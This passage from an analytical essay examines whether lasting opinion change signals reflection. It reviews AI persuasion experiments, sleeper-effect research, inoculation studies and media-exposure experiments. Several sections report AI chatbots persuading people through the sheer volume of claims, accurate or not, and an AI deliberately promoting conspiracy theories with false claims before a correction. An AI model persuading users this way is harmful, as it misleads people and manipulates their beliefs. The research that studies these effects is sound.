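The follow-up also fits poorly with the idea that opinions fade faster when people haven't thought carefully. The champion debaters took a minute and a half to write messages of about 54 words, while the AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this gave people less opportunity to examine the AI's claims and think of objections. If so, Petty and Cacioppo's theory would predict that the AI's effect would fade faster than the humans', but at least as large a share of the AI's effect lasted.

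There is good evidence that the AI was more persuasive because it gave more information. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. People's suspicion that their partner had made things up barely correlated with how much of what they heard was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). They may have taken the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case instead of weighing the reasons carefully.

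The evidence against the theory is still weak. If we treat the immediate effects as exact, the confidence intervals run from 3% to 26% for the share of its effect that the AI kept and from 0% to 26% for the humans, so the humans' effect could have lasted better. Petty and Cacioppo's prediction also compares people whose opinions changed by the same amount, but the AI's initial effect was much larger than the humans'.

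It is also uncertain whether people thought less about the AI's messages. Participants could take up to four minutes to reply, and a message of 300 words may provoke more thought than one of 50. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that studies of AI persuasion almost always measure how much people changed but not the psychological process behind the change, even though some processes may produce more lasting changes than others.

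### Repeated conversations

People often talk to the same AI many times, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest testing whether repetition makes an effect last. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of four weekly conversations with each of 770 Italian adults. Each person discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with the same AI model every week. The researchers told the models to point out fallacies in the person's arguments, but did not tell them to argue for a particular position.

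In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), participants rated after each conversation how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. People who began highly convinced rarely became much less so over the four weeks, but many participants reported a fair amount of opinion change. In the published data, one participant who had discussed climate change rated their conviction at 100, the maximum, and their opinion change at 50.

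These answers need not contradict each other. Someone can learn new reasons for a view she already holds and reasonably describe that as a change. But feeling influenced is a poor guide to whether a person has given up her old view. Participants in the Finnish deliberation events, by contrast, often reported no change even though their answers had changed.

The Talk2AI data can't show whether the conversations affected people's convictions, because the study had no control group. The final dataset also includes only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered. People who trusted AI more reported more opinion change, which suggests that these reports depend partly on trust. People with a higher need for cognition also reported more change.

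### Two chatbots with opposite moral outlooks

If durability shows that people have reached a better view through reflection, changes towards worse views should not last as long. Testing this requires pushing similar people in opposite directions and following both groups.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* with two chatbots based on GPT-4o. One reasoned as a deontologist, who judges actions by moral rules such as never intentionally harming an innocent person. The other reasoned as a utilitarian, who judges actions by their effect on everyone's well-being.

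The researchers measured people's own outlooks with 20 dilemmas about harmful actions. In ten, the benefit outweighed the harm, so a utilitarian would accept the action and a deontologist would not. In the other ten, the benefit was too small to justify the harm, so both would reject it. Comparing a person's answers to the two sets gives a separate score for each outlook. Someone who rejects every harmful action gets a high deontological score, and someone who accepts harm only when the benefit outweighs it gets a high utilitarian score.

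Participants first judged the dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with their randomly assigned chatbot before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone once more. The 124 people in the final sample had these average scores:

| Chatbot | Outlook measured | Before | After the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
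| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The deontological and utilitarian chatbots each raised people's scores for the matching outlook by over 0.8 points. Two weeks later, people who had talked to the deontological chatbot had kept 72% of their gain, and those who had talked to the utilitarian one, 81%.

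These percentages are not adjusted for any drift that would have happened anyway. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, but the two groups can be compared with each other. With the small starting differences subtracted, the gap between their deontological scores shrank from 0.88 to 0.50, a retention ratio of 0.57, and the gap between their utilitarian scores from 1.00 to 0.83, a ratio of 0.83.

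Lyu and colleagues suggest that a utilitarian shift may last better than a deontological one, because only the deontological score fell significantly after the conversations. But the two scores fell by 0.23 and 0.16 points, and these amounts are too similar in such a small sample to show a real difference.

Lyu and colleagues also interpret the persistence as "deep internalization rather than superficial agreement". A simpler possibility is that participants remembered their earlier answers, since they judged the same 20 dilemmas all three times and had discussed each one with the chatbot. The researchers consider two weeks long enough to limit the effect of memory, but a person could easily remember deciding that it was wrong to sacrifice one person to save several.

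Their second experiment makes it less likely that people had learned only a set of answers. It involved 274 Americans, including a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Talking to the deontological chatbot raised people's deontological scores, and higher scores were associated with less support for policies the conversations hadn't covered, such as compulsory organ donation and mandatory vaccination. But the researchers asked about these policies in the same session, so the result doesn't show whether this wider influence lasted.

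### Why lasting change in both directions matters

Each person was randomly assigned to a chatbot, and the two groups had almost the same moral outlook beforehand. If the assignments had been swapped, the people who became more deontological would probably have become more utilitarian, and much of that change would have lasted too.

The two outlooks give opposite answers to half the dilemmas, so at least one group moved towards the wrong answers on those. A lasting change therefore can't by itself show that reflection has found the better view, because it would show this for both groups.

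The likelihood ratio leads to the same conclusion. Suppose 100 people move towards the better of two views and 100 towards the worse, and 75 in each group keep their new opinion. Of the 150 lasting changes, half are towards the better view, the same share as before the follow-up. To find out whether changes towards the better view last more often, researchers would already have to know which view was better.

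Someone who sees durability as a sign of reflection can reply that both groups may have reflected, but on different reasons. One group heard the case for moral rules and the other heard the case for judging by results. Random assignment decided which reasons people heard, but they could still weigh those reasons for themselves. Similarly, two historians who see different halves of an archive can both reason carefully, reach opposite conclusions and still hold them years later.

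This reply is correct, because a change can be reflective without being right. Lasting change in opposite directions doesn't prove that either group failed to reflect. But if both groups did reflect, their reflection still left each with the outlook its chatbot had favoured. A researcher who wants to know what people think after careful thought therefore can't rely on either group's lasting answers.

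It also matters whether participants would endorse the change after learning how it came about. A participant who learns that she was randomly assigned the deontological chatbot, and that the other chatbot would probably have moved her the opposite way, has a reason to hear the other chatbot's case before settling on her view.

### Correcting a belief that an AI promoted

Factual beliefs might behave differently from moral ones, because the evidence usually favours one side. A belief based on falsehoods could fade faster as people come across the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues persuaded some people towards conspiracy theories and others away from them, but they could not ethically leave participants misinformed for months to see whether the false beliefs lasted.

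Instead, the researchers corrected the false beliefs in the same session. In their first experiment, talking to an AI that promoted a conspiracy theory raised participants' belief in the theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them and had an AI rebut the false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4.

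A detailed correction therefore weakened the new beliefs easily, although the fall may have been larger because people were told that the AI had been deceptive. People who feel tricked have a reason to distrust everything they heard in favour of the theory, including the parts that were true.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers also corrected false claims made by AIs that had argued against a conspiracy theory. This time, the corrections did not undo the change in belief. That could mean the drop in belief rested on sounder reasons, which would make resistance to correction a better guide to genuine reflection than durability. But people whom the AI had talked out of a conspiracy theory faced weaker opposition. They learned only that some of the AI's claims were false, while people whom it had talked into one heard a case against the theory.

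## Can a message's effect grow after it is received?

Most of the effects described so far shrank or held steady between the first measurement and the follow-up. Psychologists have also reported messages that persuaded people more after several weeks than at first, a pattern called the sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people forget why they doubted the message, so a growing change in opinion is not necessarily a better sign of reflection than a lasting one.

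### From army films to untrustworthy sources

The idea that a message's effect can grow over time comes from research on American soldiers in the Second World War. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield studied the army's propaganda films and published their results in 1949. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) describes how the three researchers surveyed soldiers either five days or nine weeks after showing them a film. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who had not was larger after nine weeks.

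Hovland and his colleagues suspected that people forget the source of a message sooner than its content. A soldier might dismiss a claim because it came from an army film, then later remember only the claim.

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The influence of source credibility on communication effectiveness*, tested this idea by attributing articles on topics such as antihistamines and atomic submarines to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trustworthy sources were more persuasive at first, but Macmillan's textbook figure *The Sleeper Effect* shows that the source no longer mattered after four weeks.

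But most participants could still name the source when asked, so they had not forgotten it. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed that people come to dissociate the message from its source, so that they still know who made the argument but no longer think of the source when they think about the topic.

If that is right, reminding people of the source should bring their doubts back. Herbert Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953 by reminding some participants of the source just before the second survey. According to Kumkale and Albarracín, agreement with the distrusted source rose by 0.11 standard deviations among people who were not reminded and fell by 0.21 among those who were. These changes fit the prediction, but neither is statistically distinguishable from zero.

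### A rise in persuasion or a narrowing gap

Researchers have used "sleeper effect" for two different results. In an absolute sleeper effect, people who distrusted a message at first come to agree with it more. In a relative one, the gap between a trusted and a distrusted source narrows, which can happen without anyone becoming more persuaded. These invented figures give average agreement on a 100-point scale:

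| | Straight after | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 40 | 40 |
| Trusted source | 60 | 50 |
| Distrusted source, relative effect | 45 | 45 |
| Distrusted source, absolute effect | 40 | 47 |

In the relative case, the gap between the sources shrinks from 15 points to 5, entirely because the trusted source's effect fades. In the absolute case, agreement with the distrusted source rises by 7 points, while agreement in the group that received no message does not change. If agreement in that group had also risen by 7 points, the message would not explain the rise.

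Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, checked the recent textbooks on their own shelves and found that about three quarters treated the sleeper effect as established. Yet no laboratory study had reported a statistically significant rise in agreement with a distrusted source. The studies had found that the gap in agreement between trusted and distrusted sources narrowed over time. The wartime result did include a significant rise, but only on some survey questions, and the researchers had given no criterion for predicting which ones.

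Gillig and Greenwald then ran seven experiments with 656 people, using messages about penicillin, medical check-ups and vitamin C. The distrusted speaker in some experiments was a "nature therapist" who opposed modern medicine, while in others the experimenters warned that the message was not necessarily factual. Agreement had not risen 10 to 14 days later, although the experiments together had a 95% chance of detecting a rise of half a point on a 15-point scale.

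Agreement with the vitamin C message rose somewhat over time, but only because the message had backfired at first. Even at the follow-up, people who had heard it agreed with it less than people who had not.

### When the effect appears

Charles Gruder and colleagues argued that most experiments had never met the conditions needed for a message's effect to grow. In *Empirical tests of the absolute sleeper effect predicted from the discounting cue* (1978), they tested for this growth under stricter conditions. The message had to be persuasive on its own, and the reason for doubting it had to cancel its effect completely at first. People then had to stop connecting the doubt with the message before the message lost its influence. Under these conditions, agreement with an article against the four-day working week rose over time. A second article, about turning at red traffic lights, produced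 no such rise.

*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reports 17 experiments designed to find a procedure that reliably produces a delayed rise in persuasion. In the first 16, people read many short messages on a computer and gave their opinions later in the same session. Only 5 of the 26 tests showed a significant rise, and in 4 of those 5, people learned the reason to doubt the message after reading it.

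The last experiment had a more realistic delay. Students read the article against the four-day week and underlined its main points. Some then read an editor's note saying that a new study had shown the article's conclusion to be false, and rated how trustworthy the article was. Their opinions were then close to those of students who had not read the article. When an interviewer phoned them six weeks later for what seemed to be an unrelated survey, these students had become significantly more opposed to the four-day week. Students who had read the note before the article showed no such rise. Only 8.4% of participants could recall what the note said.

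Pratkanis and colleagues concluded that the effect is real but occurs only when people note the important arguments, learn of the reason for doubt afterwards, and rate the source immediately after that. Few people read a newspaper this way, so the effect may be rare outside the laboratory.

### How two fading effects can produce a rise

Dissociation does not easily explain why it matters whether the warning comes before or after the message. If the link between an argument and its source weakens with time, it should weaken in either order. Pratkanis and colleagues instead proposed differential decay, in which the message and the warning act like two opposing messages that fade at different speeds. Someone who reads the warning first is more likely to argue with the message while reading it, and to store the two together in memory. Someone who reads the warning last has already taken in the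 arguments, and the warning may fade sooner than they do.

A hypothetical message might raise agreement by 20 points, with this effect halving every six weeks, while the warning lowers agreement by 20 points and its effect halves every two weeks. After t weeks, the combined effect is:

effect = 20 × (1/2)^(t/6) − 20 × (1/2)^(t/2)

The effect starts at zero, reaches 5.9 points after two weeks and 7.5 after six, then falls to 2.5 after eighteen. Agreement rises at first even though the message's own influence shrinks throughout. In one of the computer experiments, agreement also rose at short delays and fell at longer ones.

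Kelman and Hovland's reminder doesn't show which mechanism is right, because it might either reconnect the message with its source, as dissociation implies, or repeat the opposing message.

### The size of the effect

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 sets of data from 24 reports. They calculated how much agreement changed between the first measurement and a later one, on average 18 days after the message:

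| What people received | Change in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Message from a trusted source | −0.21 | −0.27 to −0.15 |
| Message alone | −0.11 | −0.21 to −0.02 |
| Message with a reason for doubt | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| No message | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.20 |

People with a reason to doubt the message came to agree with it slightly more, but so did people who had never seen it. So on average, there is only a relative sleeper effect.

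The average combines experiments with different results. Agreement rose by about 0.25 standard deviations when the reason for doubt came after the message and people were both motivated and able to think about the arguments, as Petty and Cacioppo had predicted would be necessary. This is a small absolute sleeper effect, significantly larger than the rise of 0.08 among people who saw no message.

This result comes from comparing separate experiments, so some other difference between them could explain it. The typical group given a reason for doubt also had only 27 people, too few to detect a small effect reliably.

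Some evidence suggests that forgetting is the cause. In the 11 data sets that recorded whether people remembered the reason for doubt, the effect was larger when fewer people remembered it. Kumkale and Albarracín also found more growth when the message had changed opinions less at first, as both mechanisms predict. But they acknowledge that this may be a statistical necessity. If chance makes the first measurement too low, the later one will tend to be higher regardless of what people remember.

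### A chatbot whose effect seemed to strengthen

An experiment on moral views shows how easily ordinary drift can look like a growing effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated, from 1 to 9, how immoral eight events were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again.

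For four of the events, the chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight events again.

Teng and colleagues summarised the results with a persuasion index, which is the change in a rating divided by the initial rating. A positive score means that the person moved in the direction the chatbot wanted. The averages, after the removal of two outliers, were:

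| | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversations | 0.087 | 0.158 |
| Neutral conversations | −0.020 | 0.030 |
| Difference | 0.107 | 0.128 |

Teng and colleagues report that the effect of the persuasive conversations strengthened over the two weeks. The index for those conversations nearly doubled, rising by 0.071, but the index for the neutral conversations rose too, by 0.050, so the difference between them grew by only 0.021. Their significance test implies a confidence interval of roughly 0.00 to 0.25 for the later difference, so the effect could easily have shrunk. They also found no significant change between the ratings people gave straight after the persuasive conversations and those they gave two weeks later.

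Even the difference of 0.128 is hard to interpret, because the two indices measure slightly different things. For neutral conversations, a positive score means only that the rating went up. Noisy answers tend to make a participant's high ratings fall a little and low ratings rise a little. Both changes would count as persuasion after persuasive conversations, but they would partly cancel out after neutral ones.

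Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 during the session and to 6.81 two weeks later. The average rating after neutral conversations fell by the same 0.17 points over those two weeks.

A fairer comparison uses only the events that people had rated above 5 at the start. Ratings of these events fell significantly in the two weeks after a neutral conversation, but not after one in which the chatbot argued for leniency. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, and it may well have. But the gap between the two sets of ratings narrowed, so the effect of arguing for leniency probably shrank.

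The experiment also gave participants no reason to distrust the persuasive chatbot, and they found it about as likable and convincing as the neutral one. Sleeper effects usually depend on people forgetting such distrust, so that would be an unlikely explanation if the chatbot's effect had really grown.

### Forgetting a doubt or thinking further

The students who read the editor's note had a good reason to disregard the article, and at first they did. Six weeks later the article had more influence on them, and few remembered the note. A student who learned why her opinion had changed would probably not endorse the change, since she would again know that a later study had contradicted the article.

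Forgetting can also make bad arguments from respected people more persuasive. *How People Can Become Persuaded by Weak Messages Presented by Credible Communicators* (Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento, 2017) reports a sleeper effect for weak messages. Someone might notice at the time that an expert's argument is poor, but later remember only that an expert supported the conclusion.

A sleeper effect could also weaken corrections, since belief in a false claim could rise again if people forget the correction first. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told participants that an AI had misled them, the warning came after the false claims, which is the order that favours a sleeper effect. Their detailed rebuttal may be harder to forget than an editor's note, but a correction that works at first still needs its own follow-up test.

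The retention ratio is little help in such cases. If a warning cancels a message's effect at first, calculating the ratio means dividing by zero. If the warning leaves an effect of 1 point that later grows to 5, the ratio is 5, which may only reflect people forgetting the warning rather than an unusually durable change of opinion.

A message's effect can also grow because the person reflects on it. A woman who hears an argument for a shorter working week might be unconvinced, then notice over the next month how little she gets done on Fridays and come to agree. A survey would record the same rise in agreement for her as for someone who had forgotten a warning about the message.

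Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by reminding a randomly chosen half of the participants, before the follow-up, why they had doubted the message. If forgetting caused the growth, agreement should fall back among those who get the reminder. If people had found their own reasons to agree, the reminder should make less difference, because those reasons do not depend on the original source.

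Researchers could also ask participants to list their reasons in both surveys. New reasons at the follow-up would suggest that people had kept thinking, though some might have made them up to justify an opinion they already held. To test whether further thinking causes growth, researchers could randomly assign some participants to spend time on the question between the two surveys, with the original warning in front of them so that forgetting it could not explain any growth in that group.

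## When an effect fades, has the person changed back or have the surroundings changed?

An effect can shrink without anyone returning to their old opinion, because it also shrinks when the control group moves towards the treatment group. Even when people move back, the reason may have little to do with how they formed the new opinion.

### When the control group catches up

Suppose that some residents of a coastal town read an article in favour of a flood barrier. Two months later a storm floods a town nearby, and the news covers it for weeks. These invented figures give average support for the barrier on a 100-point scale:

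| | Before | Straight after | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the article | 40 | 55 | 55 |
| Control group | 40 | 40 | 52 |
| Treatment effect | – | 15 | 3 |

The retention ratio is 3 / 15 = 0.2, which looks like severe decay. Yet if every reader kept the new opinion, nobody reverted. The news simply brought most other residents to the view that the readers already held. The fall in an effect always has two parts:

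fall in effect = fall in treatment group + rise in control group

Here that is 12 = 0 + 12, so the control group accounts for all of it.

Even this calculation can mislead, because it uses averages. The readers might have forgotten the article, dropped back to 43, and then risen 12 points with everyone else when the storm came, which would still put them at 55 after three months. A survey just before the storm would distinguish the two histories, because the readers would be at 55 in one and at 43 in the other.

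The effect of the 2019 deliberative poll in Dallas seems to have faded both because participants changed back and because the control group moved. After ten months, participants had reversed about two thirds of their overall move to the left, and the rest disappeared when Fishkin and colleagues compared them with the control group. If the effect had in fact gone by then, about a third of the fading came from the control group also moving left.

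### Why people change back

Fishkin and colleagues expect participants to lose some of the opinion changes they made at a deliberative poll as their memories fade and they return to their old company and media. They also expect new events to undo some of the changes, because the news can bring different or one-sided views of the same issues.

A woman might come to support a new railway line at a deliberative event and oppose it a year later. A survey would record the same change whatever the reason. She may have forgotten why she supported the line. A neighbour may have raised an objection she couldn't answer. Everyone at her office may be against the line, and she would rather not argue. Or the expected cost may have doubled.

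If the cost has doubled, she has a good reason to reconsider, and keeping her opinion might show that she had stopped thinking about it. The neighbour's objection could also have led her to reflect again. If she gave in to her colleagues, her return to the old view was unreflective, but she might still have weighed the reasons carefully the year before. Forgetting doesn't show that the original change was unreflective either, because people forget good reasons as well as bad ones.

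### Evidence for forgetting

The best evidence that forgetting matters comes from research on "inoculation", which means warning people about misleading claims and showing them how to refute the claims before they encounter them. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people on how long the protection lasts and why it fades.

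In their first experiment, 1,825 people estimated what share of scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Reading a misleading petition lowered these estimates by about 5 points. People who read an inoculation message before the petition raised their estimates by about 7 points. Other participants read the petition about 8 or 29 days after the message. The inoculated participants' advantage over the control group was 0.74 standard deviations with no delay, 0.38 after 8 days and 0.28 after 29.

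Some participants read the same message again after about 8 days, as a booster. At 29 days their advantage was 0.48 standard deviations. They also remembered much more of the message than people who had read it once, but were no more motivated to defend themselves against misinformation. Across the experiments, Maertens and colleagues found that how much people remembered best predicted how long the effects lasted, and that motivation played a minor part.

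The evidence that effects fade because people forget is good but not conclusive. The booster group's advantage over people who had read the message once was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.085), though the difference in memory was very clear. A second reading can also persuade people again, besides refreshing their memory. And boosters don't always work. An online game that teaches people to recognise manipulation had a large immediate effect, but the effect was no longer clearly detectable after nine days, and playing a second version did not produce a detectable effect at 29 days.

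Accurate recall made no difference in Sheen's experiment on kidney sales, perhaps because the task was different. People need to remember what was wrong with a misleading petition to resist it, but they can keep supporting kidney sales without remembering any argument for them.

### What people read in between

Competing messages can also undo a change. Chong and Druckman (2010) gave people arguments about limits on urban growth or about the Patriot Act, an American counter-terrorism law, and later gave many of them an argument for the other side. People who heard that growth limits would preserve open space tended to favour the limits, then turned against them after hearing that they would make housing more expensive. Strong arguments from both sides tended to cancel out when people heard them at the same time. When the arguments were days or weeks apart, the latest usually had more influence,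 because the earlier one no longer came readily to mind.

The exceptions were people who had formed strong opinions on hearing the first argument. Chong and Druckman connect this to how people process messages. Someone who keeps a running tally already has an opinion to defend when the next argument comes.

Participants in such experiments usually hear nothing relevant between the two messages, unlike people following a real political debate. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, tested whether this matters. They recruited 547 students and local adults for four weekly sessions, a few months after Congress passed a major health care law. In the first session, some participants read articles arguing that government health insurance for everyone would reduce inequality, while others read that it would cost too much. In the last session, each group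 read the opposite argument.

The researchers also randomised what people read in the two sessions in between. Some read only about unrelated topics, such as 3-D films. Others read more articles making the argument they had already seen. The rest had 15 minutes per session to read whatever they liked from a list of 35 articles, including four for each side. Average support for government insurance on a 7-point scale was:

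| First argument | Reading in between | After the first argument | After the opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | Nothing relevant | 5.43 | 4.47 |
| For | Own choice | 5.56 | 5.19 |
| For | Same argument repeated | 5.63 | 5.40 |
| Against | Nothing relevant | 3.75 | 5.35 |
| Against | Own choice | 3.74 | 3.95 |
| Against | Same argument repeated | 3.50 | 3.82 |

A control group that read nothing about health care stayed at about 4.9. Among people who had read nothing relevant in between, the two groups swapped sides. In the other conditions, they mostly kept the views they had formed after the first argument. The change was less secure among people who first read the argument in favour and then chose their own articles. They ended up only slightly above the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

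Opinions stayed stable when people could choose their articles because they mostly chose ones on one side. In each session, those who had started with the argument for government insurance read about one more article for it than against it, and those who had started with the argument against it did roughly the reverse. People who had read both arguments in the first session chose evenly.

Reading more also made people more certain of their opinions, including people who had started with both arguments and hardly changed their opinions. People who had started with one side and then read more found the opposing articles less effective when they later saw them. Druckman and colleagues conclude that stable opinions may reflect biased reading rather than a considered judgment of the alternatives.

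The experiment's results are a serious problem for anyone who treats durability as a sign of reflection. The argument people saw first was chosen at random, and after a little more reading they became surer of it. The last survey came straight after an opposing message, so the experiment measured resistance as well as persistence, and people's opinions showed both. Most participants were Democrats, and a list of articles in a laboratory only roughly imitates the internet, but neither fact explains why the randomly assigned groups differed.

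### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

Outside the laboratory, people return to sources they chose long ago. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, tested what happens when regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American network, watch its rival CNN for a month. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find Fox viewers who rarely watched CNN. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, they offered 304 people $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, while another 459 carried on as usual.

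The payments ran for four weeks in September 2020, during the presidential campaign. The researchers explain in an interview by Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they checked that people were watching by sending them quizzes about the programmes. Participants got 12.4 of 15 questions right on average. CNN reported heavily on the dangers of COVID-19 and on the Trump administration's failures, while Fox News concentrated on racial protests.

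Three days after the payments ended, the CNN group supported voting by post more than the control group did and was less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent ballots. They rated Donald Trump about 3 points lower on a feeling thermometer, though the experiment had no detectable effect on their votes. They were also more doubtful that Fox News would report it if Trump did something bad.

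Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that Fox News viewers who had switched to CNN were almost completely back to their old viewing habits and opinions two months later. They went back even though they knew the network left things out. Broockman and Kalla argue that partisan coverage has lasting power because regular viewing keeps replenishing viewers' beliefs.

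That explanation fits the timing, but so do others. Participants may have forgotten what they had learned from CNN, as people forget fact-checks. The election also took place between the two surveys, and Trump's claims that he had lost through fraud gave his supporters a new reason to distrust postal votes, whatever they had watched in September. Almost everyone went back to Fox News, so the experiment had no comparison group that had watched CNN for a month and then avoided both networks.

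To separate forgetting from the influence of Fox News, researchers could randomly pay some of the CNN viewers to watch no cable news after the first month and let the others do as they liked. If the change lasted only among those who avoided cable news, returning to Fox News would be the likely cause of the fading. If it faded equally in both groups, forgetting or events in the wider world would be more plausible causes. A third group that kept watching CNN would show whether the change needs continued support or only the absence of opposition.

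### Fifty years after Bennington

The best-known evidence that being around people who share an opinion can help preserve it comes from Bennington College, a women's college in Vermont. The psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied its students in the 1930s, soon after it opened. Most students came from wealthy, conservative families, while most of their teachers were liberal. In a 1936 straw poll, 62% of first-year students preferred the Republican candidate for president, compared with 15% of those in their third and fourth years.

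Newcomb and his colleagues contacted the women again around 1960. Most were still liberal, and these women tended to have husbands and friends who shared their views. Those who had become conservative again more often had conservative husbands. In *Political Attitudes over the Life Span* (1991), Duane Alwin, Ronald Cohen and Newcomb describe a further survey from 1984, when the women were mostly in their sixties. The women preferred the Democrat Walter Mondale to Ronald Reagan by about three to one, while other college-educated women of their age preferred Reagan by a similar margin.

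The students' change of opinion lasted unusually long, but it is unclear how much of it came from reflection. The students encountered new arguments at a time of mass unemployment, when a sheltered young woman had plenty of reasons to reconsider her parents' politics. Newcomb also found that the most admired students tended to be liberal, so adopting their views was a way to be accepted. Both would have made students more liberal, and the later surveys can't separate their effects.

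The studies also do not prove that liberal husbands kept the women liberal. The women chose their husbands, and those with the strongest convictions may have been the most likely both to marry liberals and to stay liberal whoever they married. If so, the original change helped create the surroundings that later supported it. The women were free to choose their company, unlike members of groups that control what people hear and whom they meet, but even freely chosen company can protect an opinion from challenge.

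### How to separate the causes

Randomising what people encounter after the treatment, as Druckman and colleagues did, gives the clearest evidence that surroundings matter. If similar people with similar new opinions keep them in one setting and lose them in another, the setting caused the difference. The design doesn't show how often people would encounter the same material in ordinary life, or whether those who changed back did so because an opposing argument was good or because they heard it last.

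Researchers can instead record what people read and watch in the meantime, without controlling it. The television data that Broockman and Kalla used to recruit participants could, in principle, also show what people watched afterwards. This would describe ordinary life better but can't establish what caused what. If people who return to Fox News lose their new opinions, watching it may have changed them back, or they may have returned because they were already changing back.

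It is easier to compare quiet issues with contested ones, and some old results fit the idea that opinions last when nobody challenges them. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes an experiment in which people read a news story either for or against regulating hog farms. Support for regulation differed between the groups by 24.1 percentage points at first and 25.2 points three weeks later. In another experiment, an argument about the economic benefits of letting Bulgaria and Romania join the European Union raised support by 1.1 points on a 7-point scale, and 0.81 points remained after two weeks.

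However, quiet issues differ from contested ones in more than the amount of opposition. Someone who had never thought about hog farms has no old opinion to return to, and she may also have no new information that would lead her to revise the one she has just formed. A quiet setting can even make an effect fade faster, because people hear nothing that supports their new opinion either. Druckman and colleagues suspect this is why the effect of Rick Perry's ads in Texas disappeared so fast. The ads ran early in a campaign for governor, when few viewers cared enough to look for more information.

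Researchers can study forgetting by asking people at the follow-up to list the reasons for their new opinion. If those who remember more reasons have kept more of their change, forgetting is a plausible cause of the fading, but people who still hold an opinion may also find it easier to think of reasons for it. A stronger test is to give the original reasons again to a random half of participants. If support returns in that half, people still find the reasons persuasive when reminded of them.

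That result alone wouldn't show that people had forgotten anything, because an argument can also persuade someone who has never heard it before. Researchers should therefore give the same reasons to part of the control group, who haven't heard them. If support rises by 8 points in both groups, the reminder worked much like a first hearing, and there is no sign that the treatment had a lasting effect. If support instead rises by 14 points in the treatment group, the original treatment probably left something that a reminder could bring back. This comparison works best if both groups have similar opinions just before the reminder, since people who already agree can't increase their support as much.

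None of these designs deals with the control group catching up. To detect that, researchers need to report each group's average separately and survey people often enough to see which group moved and when. If support in the control group jumps in the week of a flood, news of the flood is a likely cause. But researchers can't tell whether the treatment group would have kept its opinion without the flood unless a similar group missed the news.

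### Comparing changes from different settings

Surroundings affect how much durability can reveal about reflection. Suppose that on a quiet issue, 80% of reflective changes and 50% of unreflective ones last for six months. On an issue at the centre of an election campaign, suppose that only 30% of reflective changes and 10% of unreflective ones last. These figures are invented, but they show what can go wrong:

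| | Reflective changes that last | Unreflective changes that last | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet issue | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| Contested issue | 30% | 10% | 3 |

In both settings, reflective changes are more likely to last than unreflective ones. But an unreflective change on the quiet issue is more likely to last than a reflective change on the contested one. A researcher who compared those two without considering the setting would wrongly conclude that the unreflective change came from reflection.

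How long a change of opinion lasts depends partly on the surroundings. The same change can last where nobody challenges it and fade away where people hear the opposing case every evening. To learn which made people think harder, the weekend in Dallas or the conversations with an AI about conspiracy theories, researchers would have to ensure that both groups heard the same arguments after they went home.

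## Can follow-up surveys measure persistence reliably?

A change of opinion can seem to last because the people who changed back did not answer the follow-up survey, or because people remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. Researchers have remedies for both problems, but most depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm.

### Who comes back

Attrition, the loss of participants between surveys, can be large even over a short gap. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written warnings about election misinformation on 5,432 American voters just before the 2024 election. Their second survey, one to three weeks later, had 4,385 participants, a loss of 19%.

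If dropping out is unrelated to people's opinions or their group, it makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If the same kinds of people leave both groups, the comparison is still fair, but it describes only those who stayed. For example, an effect that lasted among retired people with time for surveys might have faded among everyone else.

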